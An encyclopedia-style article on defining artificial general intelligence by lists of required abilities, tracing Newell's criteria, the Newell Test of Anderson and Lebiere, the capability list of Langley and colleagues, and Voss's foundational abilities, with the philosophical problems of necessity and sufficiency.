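# Defining artificial general intelligence by lists of required abilities

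## What it means to define AGI by a list of abilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose abilities are broad rather than confined to one task. Researchers who use the term roughly agree on this but disagree about what else a system needs. Some list separate abilities, such as perception, planning, learning and the use of language, that a system must have to count as generally intelligent. Such a definition or specification is an ability list. The practice goes back at least to 1980, when the cognitive scientist Allen Newell set out criteria for theories of the human mind. The AI laboratory Google DeepMind took it up again in 2026 with a list of ten faculties.

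The founders of artificial intelligence in the 1950s wanted machines with the general abilities of a human mind. Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), describes how mainstream research moved away from that aim in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because it had proved difficult, and turned to special-purpose programs. Between about 2004 and 2007, a small group of researchers, many of them outside the mainstream, returned to the original goal. They added the "G" in "AGI" to distinguish their work from the problem-specific research by then known as "AI". They then needed a description of their goal that excluded special-purpose programs.

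### Why a chess champion had to fail

The standard example of such a program was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in 1997. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to the book that launched the field, Pennachin and Goertzel used "narrow AI" for programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. Chess was the first area they named.

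Deep Blue's construction shows how narrow its abilities were. In *Deep Blue*, its designers Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe a 30-processor computer with 480 purpose-built chess chips. Each chip contained a move generator, an eight-by-eight array of logic circuits that was in effect "a silicon chessboard". Another part of the chip scored positions by looking for some 8,000 features, including king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces. The team could adjust the weight of a feature but could not add a new one to the hardware. In its longer searches during the match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions per second. Much of that speed came from building chess into the circuits, which made them useless for other tasks.

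In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues objected that Deep Blue and Watson relied on programmers to adapt them to new tasks. Deep Blue could not apply its chess skill to another domain unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, handled far more subjects than Deep Blue, but engineers would have had to reprogram it and score new data by hand to move it into insurance or call-centre work. Adams and colleagues compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before every new kind of task.

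A system can also be narrow within a single domain. In chess, for example, Deep Blue could only play the game. In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, a summary of an October 2008 workshop at the University of Michigan, Laird, Wray and colleagues wrote that a system with some competence in chess should be able to play the game, teach it, comment on other people's games and perhaps invent and play variants.

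Existing definitions and tests did not help much. Laird and colleagues found no practical guidance for comparing actual systems in a large survey of definitions of intelligence. They also rejected the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, as imprecise and lacking the intermediate challenges needed to measure progress. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that passing the test would be enough for general intelligence but that an AGI might well fail it, since a program without a human body could hardly talk convincingly about having the flu. A list is more workable because researchers can check a candidate system against each item. Even *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), which criticizes every current family of AGI definitions, accepts that lists are useful for this kind of diagnosis.

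### The logical form of a list

In its strictest form a list definition reads:

*A system S is an AGI if and only if S has A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ.*

In symbols, AGI(S) ⇔ A₁(S) ∧ A₂(S) ∧ … ∧ Aₙ(S), where ∧ means "and".

"If and only if" joins two claims. "Only if" makes each item on the list necessary, so a system that lacks any one of them is not an AGI. "If" makes the items jointly sufficient, so a system that has all of them is an AGI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* illustrates the difference with a square, which must have four sides and be a regular figure, with equal sides and equal angles. Neither condition is sufficient alone, since a trapezoid has four sides and an equilateral triangle is regular, but any figure that meets both is a square.

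Because the items hang together by "and", strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. Deep Blue could have played chess ten times better without getting any closer to passing. (Some lists relax this by giving scores instead of a yes or no.)

Philosophers test a definition of this form by looking for counterexamples. A definition of a square as any closed four-sided figure is too broad, because it includes trapezoids. Adding that a square must be red makes the definition too narrow, because it excludes blue squares. A counterexample only has to be possible, since the definition is supposed to hold for every possible square. A definition of AGI that includes Deep Blue is too broad, and one that requires the ability to smell is probably too narrow, because it is easy to conceive of a generally intelligent mind that has no sense of smell.

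A list can exclude Deep Blue with a single necessary condition that Deep Blue fails, such as Adams and colleagues' requirement that new tasks should not call for reprogramming. Researchers who mainly wanted to exclude narrow systems therefore did not need to claim that their lists were sufficient for AGI, and several explicitly did not. *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (Laird and Wray, 2010) presents its requirements as hypotheses about what is necessary for human-level intelligence and assumes that the list is "not yet sufficient" to guarantee it. Adams and colleagues likewise treated their features of a suitable test environment as necessary but not sufficient. They also listed human competencies, but said that cognitive science could not yet support anything close to a complete list.

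It is harder to show that a list of abilities is sufficient for AGI than to show that any one of them is necessary. An argument that planning is necessary can concentrate on planning, but an argument for sufficiency has to establish that the list omits nothing, even though nobody had built an AGI when these lists appeared. It also has to establish that the listed abilities add up to one intelligence. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later collection on AGI theory, Wang and Goertzel write that most AGI researchers believe a general-purpose system cannot be made by bundling special-purpose ones. Suppose an engineer wrote a separate program for every item on a list, each as specialised as Deep Blue, and combined them in one system. The system would satisfy every item, yet its planning program might be unable to use anything its language program had learned. Laird and Wray saw a related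 danger in building systems step by step, since a design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the others without losing the ones it already meets.

An ability listed as necessary for AGI may reflect a fact about human beings and not about intelligence. Pennachin and Goertzel listed five abilities for an AGI that would roughly emulate human intelligence, but they qualified one of them, the ability to solve problems in particular domains with particular efficiency, with "most probably". People have this ability because evolution gave them specialised circuitry for vision, language and social life. Pennachin and Goertzel conceded that a system with enough purely general ability might manage without it.

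Recent lists come closer to treating their abilities as sufficient for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives an "AGI Score" of 100 per cent to a system that solves all the tasks for ten broad abilities. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) more cautiously hypothesises that its ten faculties capture the key capabilities a highly general and highly capable system needs.

### Three kinds of item

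The items A₁ to Aₙ can be of different kinds. Adams and colleagues, twelve researchers whose article grew out of a 2009 workshop, used three kinds, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

A competency is something an observer can see a system do, whatever mechanism produces it. For example, a tester can check for learning by imitation by demonstrating an unfamiliar action and watching whether the system can then perform it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* lists only competencies so that it does not favour any particular way of building a system.

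An architectural requirement is something the system's design must support. One that Adams and colleagues adopted from Laird and Wray is incremental online learning, which means learning from experience as it arrives, while acting, without separate retraining. Observing a system's behaviour may not be enough to tell whether it meets this requirement. If engineers retrained a system every night on the day's records, it might improve from day to day much as an online learner would, but it would still fail the requirement.

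The remaining items describe the environment. Adams and colleagues ask for one that is "dynamic and open", meaning that the system cannot rely on a fixed library of objects, relations and events. Chess, by contrast, has six types of piece on 64 squares and rules that never change. Because these items are features of the world rather than abilities, they enter the definition indirectly, as a requirement that the system cope with such a world. A tester has to find or build that world before the requirement can be tested.

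Laird and Wray derived their design requirements from the characteristics of environments, tasks and agents, reasoning that a certain kind of world requires a certain kind of mind. This derivation is open to challenge wherever more than one design could cope with the same world. In a later discussion of similar criteria, Laird wrote that constraints on structure seem "less fundamental" than constraints on behaviour, because structural constraints restrict how a system does something rather than what it does.

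### What a cognitive architecture is

Architectural requirements make sense only if one can distinguish a system's design from the knowledge it holds. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, define a cognitive architecture as the fixed structure of memories, processes and representations that an agent uses for every task. They compare it to the architecture of a house, which includes the foundation, roof and rooms but not the furniture, which corresponds to the agent's beliefs and learned skills.

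Soar, which researchers have developed since the early 1980s, is one of the oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, describes a working memory for the current situation and three long-term symbolic memories: procedural memory for skills, semantic memory for facts and episodic memory for past experiences. A separate spatial-visual system handles images. In each cycle, Soar takes in new information, and rules in procedural memory propose and evaluate possible actions. A fixed decision procedure picks one action, and further rules carry it out. When the agent's knowledge is not enough to choose or carry out an action, Soar treats the obstacle as a subproblem and works on it with the same cycle. It then stores the result as a new rule so that the agent can act directly the next time.

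Laird gives an example that uses most of these parts. Someone tells a Soar agent to imagine the word "WOW". Rules in procedural memory parse the sentence using word meanings from semantic memory, and the spatial-visual system forms the image. When told to turn the word upside down, the agent rotates the image and recognises "MOM". When asked when it last saw that person's sister, it looks up its aunt in semantic memory and then searches episodic memory for their latest meeting. The architecture contains nothing about aunts or upside-down words. The same modules, loaded with different knowledge, have controlled robots and characters in computer games. By contrast, much of Deep Blue's fixed design was specific to chess.

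Langley and colleagues point out that a cognitive architecture may supply a capability directly or only provide the means to supply it through knowledge. In 2022, Laird reported that Rosie, an agent built in Soar, could learn tasks from an instructor in restricted natural language, but that a newly built Soar agent did not have this ability automatically. Rosie therefore had some language competency that the Soar architecture did not itself provide. If the listed requirement is only "uses language", it is unclear whether the architecture or an agent built in it must meet that requirement.

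### Lists, single principles and two questions

Other researchers define intelligence without listing abilities. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for what dozens of existing definitions had in common and defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition does not name learning or understanding, because an agent that lacked them would not succeed in many environments. In 2019, François Chollet proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Such definitions avoid the risk of leaving an ability off a list, but they can be hard to apply. The mathematical version of Legg and Hutter's definition covers every environment a computer could simulate, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), an attempt to make it usable, acknowledges that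 the original cannot evaluate real agents directly.

Defining AGI by a list raises two questions that a single principle avoids. One is whether other items would have served equally well. Published lists differ, but that does not settle the question, because a concept can have several correct definitions. A square can be defined as a regular four-sided figure or as a closed plane figure with four equal sides that meet at right angles. Two lists of abilities could likewise differ in every word and admit exactly the same systems, in which case the choice between them is a matter of convenience. The choice becomes a problem when changing the items changes which systems pass and nobody can give a reason for preferring one result to the other.

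A list can also be tested for missing items by looking for a system, real or imagined, that has every listed ability and still falls short of general intelligence. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* reports two objections of this kind, that lists are never complete and that a collection of narrow capabilities is not obviously general intelligence. A missing ability can simply be added, but if the listed abilities fail to work together, the list needs an item about their integration, because another ability of the same sort will not help. Pennachin and Goertzel's list includes such an item, which requires that the system be able to use its general and specialised capabilities together "in a unified way". If the abilities on a list are presented only as necessary, a missing item does not make the list wrong, but the list can then be used only to rule systems out.

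## Newell's criteria for a theory of the mind, 1980 to 2003

Newell drew up his criteria for scientists who wanted to explain the human mind, and other researchers only later turned such lists into specifications for machines. He thought psychologists were doing good experiments whose results did not add up to a theory. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1972) described how they discovered one phenomenon after another and tried to make sense of them through pairs of opposites, such as nature versus nurture or serial versus parallel processing. He accepted that the phenomena were real but doubted that settling the oppositions one at a time would ever produce an account of the whole mind.

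Theories of short-term memory were one of Newell's examples. Psychologists had proposed various limits on how much people can hold in mind, but he complained in 1992 that nobody had shown how a person with such a limited memory could still function intelligently. A theory that correctly predicted which words people remember from a list would still be wrong if it implied that they could not follow a story they were reading.

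Newell's remedy was to require one theory to satisfy many constraints at once. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) pointed out in *Symbolic architectures for cognition* that almost everything a person does uses perception, memory, decision making and movement together, so a theory of only one of them leaves the others unexamined. Constraints also exclude more designs together than each does alone. It is easy to imagine a mechanism that can do anything very slowly, or one that does a single thing fast, but far fewer mechanisms are both fast and flexible.

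### Two lists of thirteen

Newell published the first version of his list in *Physical symbol systems* (1980), which he wrote for the first conference on cognitive science. The paper is mainly about physical symbol systems, which are systems that can hold and manipulate symbols and can exist in the physical world, such as programmed computers. The criteria took up less than two pages, and he gave them no more space when he revised them for his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). Both versions have thirteen items, but some items differ. The table matches them by subject and keeps Newell's numbering.

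| Subject | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | 1. Behave as an almost arbitrary function of the environment | 1. Behave flexibly, depending on the environment |
| Speed | 2. Operate in real time | 3. Operate in real time |
| Rationality | 3. Behave rationally, adapting effectively | 2. Behave adaptively, in pursuit of goals |
| Knowledge | 4. Use vast knowledge of the environment | 4. Operate in a rich and complex environment: perceive changing detail, use vast knowledge, control a body that can move in many ways |
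| Robustness | 5. Cope with error, the unexpected and the unknown | (part of 4) |
| Symbols | 6. Use symbols and abstractions | 5. Use symbols and abstractions |
| Language | 7. Use natural language | 6. Use natural and artificial language |
| Self | 8. Show self-awareness and a sense of self | 10. Be self-aware and have a sense of self |
| Learning | 9. Learn from the environment | 7. Learn from the environment and from experience |
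| Development | 10. Acquire capabilities through development | 8. Acquire capabilities through development |
| Social life | (none) | 9. Act autonomously, but within a social community |
| Evolution | 11. Arise through evolution | 13. Arise through evolution |
| Brain | 12. Be realisable within the brain | 11. Be realisable as a neural system |
| Physical form | 13. Be realisable as a physical system | (part of 11) |
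| Growth | (none) | 12. Be constructible by the growth of an embryo |

The total stayed at thirteen because Newell removed two items by merging and added two, on social life and embryonic growth. The 1989 chapter lists ten items, the same as the 1990 list but without the items on the brain, embryonic growth and evolution.

Flexibility came first in every version of Newell's list. In 1980 he used the term to mean computational universality, the ability to compute anything that any computer could, given enough time and memory. He spent most of the paper proving that his symbol systems had it. People do not strictly have it, since their memories are finite and they make mistakes, but he thought the comparison was still apt. People can become expert at air-traffic control or computer programming, which evolution cannot have prepared them for.

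Newell and colleagues argued that an agent needs a very large memory because a complex world offers many useful things to know, and competitors will learn them if the agent doesn't. They were much less sure about self-awareness, which they kept on the list while admitting that its function in the mind was not evident.

Newell based the list on what scientifically informed people already know about human beings, and acknowledged that there was "no way to know how complete the list is". He aimed for coverage and did not try to make the items independent. Using symbols and using language might turn out to be one requirement, and both might follow from flexibility, so the number thirteen has no theoretical significance.

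### The Newell Test

In 2003 the psychologist John Anderson and the computer scientist Christian Lebiere turned the criteria into an evaluation scheme in "The Newell Test for a theory of cognition", published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They worked at Carnegie Mellon University, as Newell had until his death in 1992. They started from the 1980 list, merged its two items about physical realisation and arrived at twelve criteria. (Their abstract announces twelve but names eleven. The missing one is consciousness, which they had tended to regard as a by-product with no function of its own. They graded it anyway, because Newell's point was that theorists should not pick and choose.)

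Anderson and Lebiere also rewrote the criterion about symbols. By a symbol, Newell meant a pattern inside the system that gives access to knowledge stored elsewhere in it, much as a memory address does in a computer. Anderson and Lebiere thought he had confused a mechanism with its function, and that a test requiring symbols would be biased against theories without them. They asked instead whether a theory could explain how people combine what they know, as in inference, metaphor and analogy. One commentator, Sylvain Sirois, thought the new wording still favoured theories from the symbolic tradition.

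Anderson and Lebiere graded two theories, their own ACT-R and classical connectionism. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture with a memory for facts and a set of if-then rules. Numerical quantities learned from experience determine which fact it retrieves and which rule it applies, and it can apply only one rule at a time. Classical connectionism is the family of neural network models that became prominent in the 1980s. These models consist of simple connected units and learn by making small adjustments to the connection strengths, using methods such as backpropagation.

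The authors originally planned to give ACT-R letter grades. Reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory, and they felt they could not credibly score their own work against a rival's. So they instead ranked each theory's performance on each criterion relative to its performance on the other criteria.

| Criterion | Question used for grading | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Is it computationally universal, with human-like failures? | Mixed | Better |
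| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Would its behaviour be useful in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge base | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
| Dynamic behaviour | Can its agents survive in changing environments? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
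| Natural language | Could it take a language proficiency test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what conscious phenomena are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Can it produce the variety of human learning? | Better | Better |
| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities develop? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it relate to evolution and to other species? | Worst | Worst |
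| Brain | Do its parts map onto processes in the brain? | Best | Worse |

ACT-R did best on real-time performance because each of its processing steps takes a specified time. Undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon were building models that predicted how long people would take to do a task without first fitting parameters to the data. Connectionists often had to convert the activity of their units into reaction times with a more or less arbitrary formula.

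Neither theory had been shown to handle knowledge on a human scale. Classical networks suffered from catastrophic interference, in which new learning overwrites old. The largest ACT-R effort, an implementation of the lexical database WordNet with more than 400,000 items, had not yet been analysed. Anderson and Lebiere rated connectionism "Better" on language, even though they judged its models hardly ready to take the SAT, the American college entrance test. Large language models, which are also neural networks trained by backpropagation, have since done well on the SAT and on much harder tests.

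Every theory graded in this way receives one Best, four Betters, two Mixeds, four Worses and one Worst, however good or bad it is. Researchers can use the grades to decide where to direct their effort within a theory, but the grades cannot show that a theory satisfies any criterion or that it beats another theory. Wayne Gray, Michael Schoelles and Christopher Myers, who used ACT-R to study how people operate technology, nevertheless compared theories by counting their grades on the six criteria that mattered most to them. ACT-R had one Best, four Betters and one Worse, while connectionism had two Betters, two Mixeds and two Worses, and they took this as support for their choice of ACT-R. Anderson and Lebiere did not object to others comparing theories by the criteria, but a fair comparison would need a new set of grades on an absolute scale.

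### Was the list complete, and was it arbitrary?

The journal printed 24 commentaries with the article, followed by a reply from Anderson and Lebiere. Many commentators wanted a different model graded, usually their own, and others questioned the list of criteria.

The philosopher Joseph Agassi compared Newell's list with the Turing test. An interrogator in a Turing test can probe for any human characteristic, so nobody has to list the characteristics in advance. An explicit list could do the same job only if it were complete, and Newell's was not. Anderson and Lebiere had already granted this in their article, writing that one could imagine a system that met every criterion and still did not correspond to the human mind. In their reply, they defended the list as a means of improving theories. They recalled that the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, Newell's long-time collaborator,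 used to say that if people only wanted to know whether a theory was wrong, they could all go home. He wanted to know how it was wrong and how to improve it. This is a good defense of the list as a diagnostic tool, but it would not work for a definition, which has to settle whether something qualifies.

Petros Gelepithis, a cognitive scientist at Kingston University, accused John Anderson and Christian Lebiere of choosing their criteria without justification. He said they had stayed close to Newell's 1980 list although Newell's 1990 book was far more comprehensive, and in doing so had dropped the only item with a social element. He also criticized them for leaving out emotion, creativity and culture. Gelepithis compared Newell's 1990 list and the Newell Test with his own 1999 list, which included creativity and emotion, and concluded that none of the three gave necessary and sufficient conditions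 for a theory of mind. He argued that because the mind is a system, the criteria for a theory of it should also form a system, with stated relations between them.

Anderson and Lebiere agreed that emotion and social behaviour were well justified as criteria. They replied that they had not tried to be exhaustive and had wanted a manageable number of criteria from an authority other than themselves. Borrowing a list makes it harder for authors to tailor a test to their own theory, but it leaves open whether Newell's choices were arbitrary. He had given little argument for his items and had changed several within ten years. Anderson and Lebiere did not take up the proposal for a system of criteria.

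David Spurrett, a philosopher at the University of Natal, thought the list lacked embodiment, by which he meant having a body in an environment and making use of both. He cited a 1994 study of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes together. Players often rotate a shape on the screen to see whether it will fit, because this is quicker and more reliable than rotating it in the mind. A theory that places all thinking inside the head would leave this out. Spurrett considered whether "dynamic behaviour" already covered embodiment, but found that Anderson and Lebiere's account of it was mostly about coping with surprises.

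They replied that Newell's fourth item of 1990, with its demands on perception and movement, came close to what Spurrett wanted, and that Newell might have reorganised his list for similar reasons. By working from the 1980 version, they had therefore lost something Newell had added. They thought Spurrett had judged ACT-R too harshly on embodiment, given its record in modelling how people use computers, though they hoped someone would try it on robots.

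The psychologist Richard Young objected to Anderson and Lebiere's use of universality to grade flexibility. An architecture either can compute everything a computer can or it can't, whereas human flexibility is a matter of degree, since people find some tasks much easier to learn than others. The measure was also awkward for Anderson and Lebiere because they denied that ACT-R could be programmed to do whatever a programmer wanted, which is what universality means.

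Young proposed a graded measure that he called compliancy. To model a task, a researcher adds task-specific rules to an architecture. The model is compliant if these rules mostly work with the architecture's own tendencies rather than override them to produce the behaviour. A task is easy for an architecture if a compliant model can perform it, and in a good theory of the mind, the tasks people find easy should also be easy for the architecture. Anderson and Lebiere called this a superior version of their criterion, although Young had not yet defined what makes one model more compliant than another.

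### Criteria that apply only to people

Anderson and Lebiere divided their twelve criteria into nine functions that the mind must perform and three constraints on how it comes to perform them: development, evolution and the brain. Newell and colleagues had similarly discussed evolution and the brain separately from the functional requirements in 1989.

Two of these constraints, arising through evolution and being realisable in a brain, cannot help to define intelligence in machines. Evolution is part of the history of the human mind, and requiring it would exclude every engineered machine, whatever it could do. The embryo item of 1990 would exclude them too. Being realisable in a brain is a sensible requirement for a theory of human thought, but an artificial system might work in a way that no network of neurons could reproduce and be no less intelligent. Development is a less obvious case,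 because a machine might well acquire its abilities in stages, as a child does. However, Anderson and Lebiere conceded that in some hypothetical world these abilities could emerge fully formed, so development is not necessary for general intelligence either.

The nine functions are easier to apply to machines, but Anderson and Lebiere judged several of them by similarity to people. In their test, "real time" meant the time people take. ACT-R cannot press a button less than a tenth of a second after a visual signal, and it cannot remember a long list of digits read out at one per second unless it has learned special memory techniques. Both limits counted in its favour as a theory because people have them too. Another commentator, Niels Taatgen, wanted to go further and penalise theories for predicting behaviour that people never show. An engineer who wants a capable machine would not count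 a faster response or a better memory as a defect. The criteria can therefore specify an artificial agent only if the standard changes from matching human performance to performing at least as well as people do.

### A list for artificial agents

The 2009 survey by Langley, Laird and Rogers, which supplied the definition of a cognitive architecture used earlier, contains a list that suits this purpose better. It gives nine capabilities that an architecture may support:

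- recognition and categorisation, which relate a situation or object to known patterns and concepts
- decision making and choice between possible actions
- perception and situation assessment, which combine what the agent senses into a wider picture of its surroundings
- prediction and monitoring, so that the agent can anticipate events and notice when they turn out differently
- problem solving and planning
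- reasoning and belief maintenance, which cover drawing conclusions and revising them when the evidence changes
- execution and action
- interaction and communication with other agents
- remembering, reflection and learning

The list by Langley and his co-authors leaves out the brain, evolution and development, and it has no separate item for a sense of self. It has separate items for several things that Newell had left inside broader items or had not mentioned, including planning, prediction and pattern recognition. An engineer can read the list as a set of functions to build. Langley and his co-authors wrote that an architecture strictly needs only a few of these functions, such as recognition and decision making, but that the full range of human-level activity seems to require them all.

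Some of Newell's criteria reappear elsewhere in the survey as standards for evaluating an architecture. These include rationality, quick reaction to changes, efficiency as knowledge grows, and autonomy over long periods. Newell had listed things an agent does, such as planning, together with properties of how it does them, such as speed, and the survey separates the two. A system could have all nine capabilities and still be too slow to use any of them in time, so the capability list alone does not replace Newell's. In 2010 Laird, who had helped write the ten-item version in 1989, returned to the design of the architecture itself in twelve requirements published with Wray.

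## Voss's core requirements and foundational abilities, 2002 to 2007

Peter Voss wanted to build a mind, rather than describe an existing one as Newell had, and he asked how little a machine would need at the start if it could learn the rest. Voss was an electronics engineer who had taken a business-software company public and then spent five years studying philosophy, psychology and earlier AI research. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) set out his conclusions and described a prototype that his new company, Adaptive A.I. Inc., was developing. The essay appeared online in August 2002 and became a chapter of the 2007 book that launched the field. In a 2026 interview, Boom Room's *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*, Voss recalled that he, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg had come up with the term "artificial general intelligence" while looking for that book's title.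 They had considered "Real AI" but found it too provocative.

### The ability to learn anything

Voss defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills that a system needs to acquire a wide range of specific knowledge or, more briefly, as "the ability to learn anything (in principle)". Knowledge that a system already has does not count as general intelligence. A program that could diagnose every known disease would not qualify if programmers had entered all its knowledge and it could not learn more by itself.

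The learning also has to meet three conditions:

- *Autonomous* learning happens through exposure to the world and through experiment, so nobody has to prepare each lesson.
- *Goal-directed* learning serves goals, which may come from the designer, the user or the system itself. Goals also help the system pick out the small part of the incoming data that is worth learning.
- *Adaptive* learning adds new knowledge to old, takes account of context and adjusts when goals or surroundings change.

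Voss placed animals and people on a single scale of adaptability, from fixed inborn responses through the flexible learning of dogs to human adaptability. He accepted that making a system more general can make it worse at particular tasks. He thought Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also made it learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose illness. A system may therefore still be general even if a specialised system outperforms it at the specialised task.

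### Three parts and five abilities

The essay contains two lists. The first names parts that a system must have in order to gather knowledge, which makes them architectural requirements. Voss called them "irreducible":

1. senses that obtain features from a real or virtual world
2. a coherent means of storing the resulting knowledge
3. adaptive mechanisms for output and action

One of the tests he planned for the prototype, a simulated security monitor for a factory or office building, requires all three. The monitor watches video screens and alarm panels until it has learned what the building normally looks like. A trainer then shows it examples of minor disturbances, and it has to store both kinds of pattern. It signals green for normal, yellow for a minor disturbance and red for anything else. It normally scans at low resolution, and it has to learn to look more closely when something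 seems wrong, so that it can tell yellow from red. If the building changes, the monitor has to learn the new normal state by watching, without a programmer's help.

Looking more closely is an example of attention, which Voss also called essential because the world contains far more data than any system can process. Neither list includes attention. In the prototype, attention was a kind of action, since the mechanism that controlled movement also controlled the senses.

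The second list names five foundational abilities, which Voss offered as "a first approximation". Another planned test, the maze explorer, can illustrate them. The explorer moves through a two-dimensional virtual world full of objects, some moving and some solid. Some kinds of object are good for it and others bad, and it has to find the hidden good ones.

1. *Remember and recognise patterns that represent coherent features of reality.* The explorer must recognise a kind of object even though no two sightings of it are identical. The prototype stored each pattern with a tolerance, merged close matches into it and deleted patterns that proved unimportant.
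2. *Relate patterns by similarity, difference and association.* If one kind of object often lies near a reward, seeing it should make the explorer expect the reward. The prototype linked patterns that occurred close together in time or space, and activating one pattern made those linked to it easier to recognise.
3. *Learn and perform a variety of actions.* The explorer controls its own direction and speed. It can discover useful movements at random, or an operator can teach it tricks, as one would a dog.
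4. *Evaluate and encode feedback from a goal system.* After running into a bad object, the explorer should become less likely to approach others of the same kind. The prototype strengthened or weakened its links between stimuli and responses through reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward and punishment.
5. *Adjust its own control parameters.* The explorer has to decide, for instance, how much time to spend exploring and how much to spend on routes it already knows. The prototype could monitor and change such settings through a special input and output channel, the "system probe".

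The software ran on an ordinary PC with 512 megabytes of memory. Voss wrote that, even without tuning, it could process several complex patterns per second against a store of well over a million features.

A third test was the sight assistant, which had to learn the names of at least a hundred objects and move a simulated eye on spoken command. Voss conceded that other programs had performed similar tasks many times, but he thought it significant for a single system to do them all without task-specific programming. He also wanted the tests to show whether the five abilities worked together. This directly addressed the worry that a bundle of special-purpose programs could satisfy a list item by item. The essay gives no scores for the tests, and Voss withheld some of the algorithms as proprietary, so outsiders could not repeat the work.

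### Can five abilities produce language and logic?

Newell had made language a separate criterion, as did Anderson and Lebiere, but Voss left it off his list. He assumed in his model that higher-level cognition needs "no additional foundational functions", because abstract thought, language and logic are all elaborations of the five abilities. He called this point controversial.

Voss defined general intelligence by what a system can learn, so an AGI does not need to have language from the start, only to be able to acquire it. His short list of five foundational abilities is sufficient if every system that has them can also learn language, logic and everything else that people learn, because adding the ability to learn those things to the list would then exclude no system. The list is too short if learning any of them requires a further mechanism.

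Voss and Shane Legg make the sufficiency claim outright in a part of the essay they wrote together. They contrast Voss's view with that of researchers in robotics and embodied cognition who thought intelligence always fits a particular environment, as an animal fits its ecological niche. They reply that people cope with problems far outside any niche. This is a good reason to believe that some set of abilities is enough for general intelligence, but it does not identify the set.

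Voss defended his own list of five by arguing that animals and people are similar. He cited work in cognitive psychology that treats pattern processing as the basis of all higher thought. He added that genetics, the evolutionary timetable and child development point to relatively small differences between humans and the higher animals. He thought most of the work would be over once a machine could learn concepts as well as a higher primate or a young child, and he called pursuing language or formal logic before then "a costly sideshow".

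The evidence does not fully support the conclusion. A short evolutionary interval limits how much new machinery can have appeared, but one small addition might have made high-level cognition possible. Voss himself wrote that high-level cognition requires "modest structural improvements" on animal capability, but he did not specify them.

A chimpanzee seems to have all five abilities. It recognises and relates patterns, learns actions, responds to reward and has some control over its own attention. Yet nobody has taught a chimpanzee algebra. Voss could answer that it has the abilities to too low a degree, and he did expect a human-level system to need far more storage and processing power than his prototype. But then the list is sufficient only above some threshold for each ability, and he gave no thresholds.

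Voss listed ten higher-level functions that he planned to add to the prototype, and said they all derived from the lower-level foundations. A system might manage two of them, learning logic and acquiring structured language, through study. Others look more like engineering work, such as feeding the system's internal activity back into itself so that it can keep processing without input. If a programmer has to write that mechanism, it is hard to say why it counts as an elaboration of the five abilities rather than a sixth. To settle this, someone would have to build a system with only the five and see whether it acquires structured language.

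### Requirements of intelligence or features of a prototype?

Voss introduced his detailed account of the abilities as "based on our particular implementation". He added that any AGI would generally need the same features in some form. Some of these features follow from his definition, while others seem to come from the prototype.

The three parts follow fairly directly. A system cannot learn about a world without some input from it, and it cannot accumulate knowledge without storing it. It needs output because Voss wanted it to learn through experiment, which requires acting. He did not ask for much input or output, citing Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as highly intelligent people with severely limited senses or movement. Two of the five abilities, learning actions and encoding feedback, also follow from the demand for goal-directed learning.

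The two items about patterns depend on Voss's belief that all cognition, including formal reasoning, is pattern processing. Someone who thought that a mind works by manipulating statements would have written "store facts and draw inferences" instead. "Pattern" may be broad enough to cover statements too, but then the items exclude very little.

Self-adjustment is the hardest requirement to derive from Voss's definition. He argued that any complex interactive learning system has many settings, such as its learning rate and tolerance for noise, and must be able to control them. This is plausible for systems like his. But a system with fixed settings that worked well everywhere might still learn anything, and nothing in the definition would exclude it.

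The detailed account follows the program's design more closely than the list of five abilities does. Forgetting has its own heading, although it is not one of the five, because a program that continuously stores patterns has to delete some. Feedback from goals, which is on the list, has no heading and is mentioned only in a sentence on reinforcement learning.

### How the lists changed

Two decades later, Voss and Mlađan Jovanović, a computer scientist at Singidunum University in Belgrade, gave twelve essential requirements in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023). By 2026 Voss had reduced them to three. The table compares these lists with the 2002 essay.

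| Subject | 2002 | August 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Part of the definition | Learn incrementally in real time; adapt or unlearn what it knows | Learn incrementally in real time from limited data |
| Recognition | Foundational ability | Identify known things from partial or similar input | (none) |
| Concepts | Relate patterns to one another | Generalise and form new concepts and analogies | Form abstract concepts |
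| Action | Foundational ability | Learn action sequences by imitation, exploration, instruction and other means | (none) |
| Feedback from goals | Foundational ability | One of several ways to learn actions | (none) |
| Self-control | Adjust its own control parameters | Reason about and control its own thinking | Metacognition |
| Language | Elaboration of the five abilities | Learn language by understanding it | (none) |
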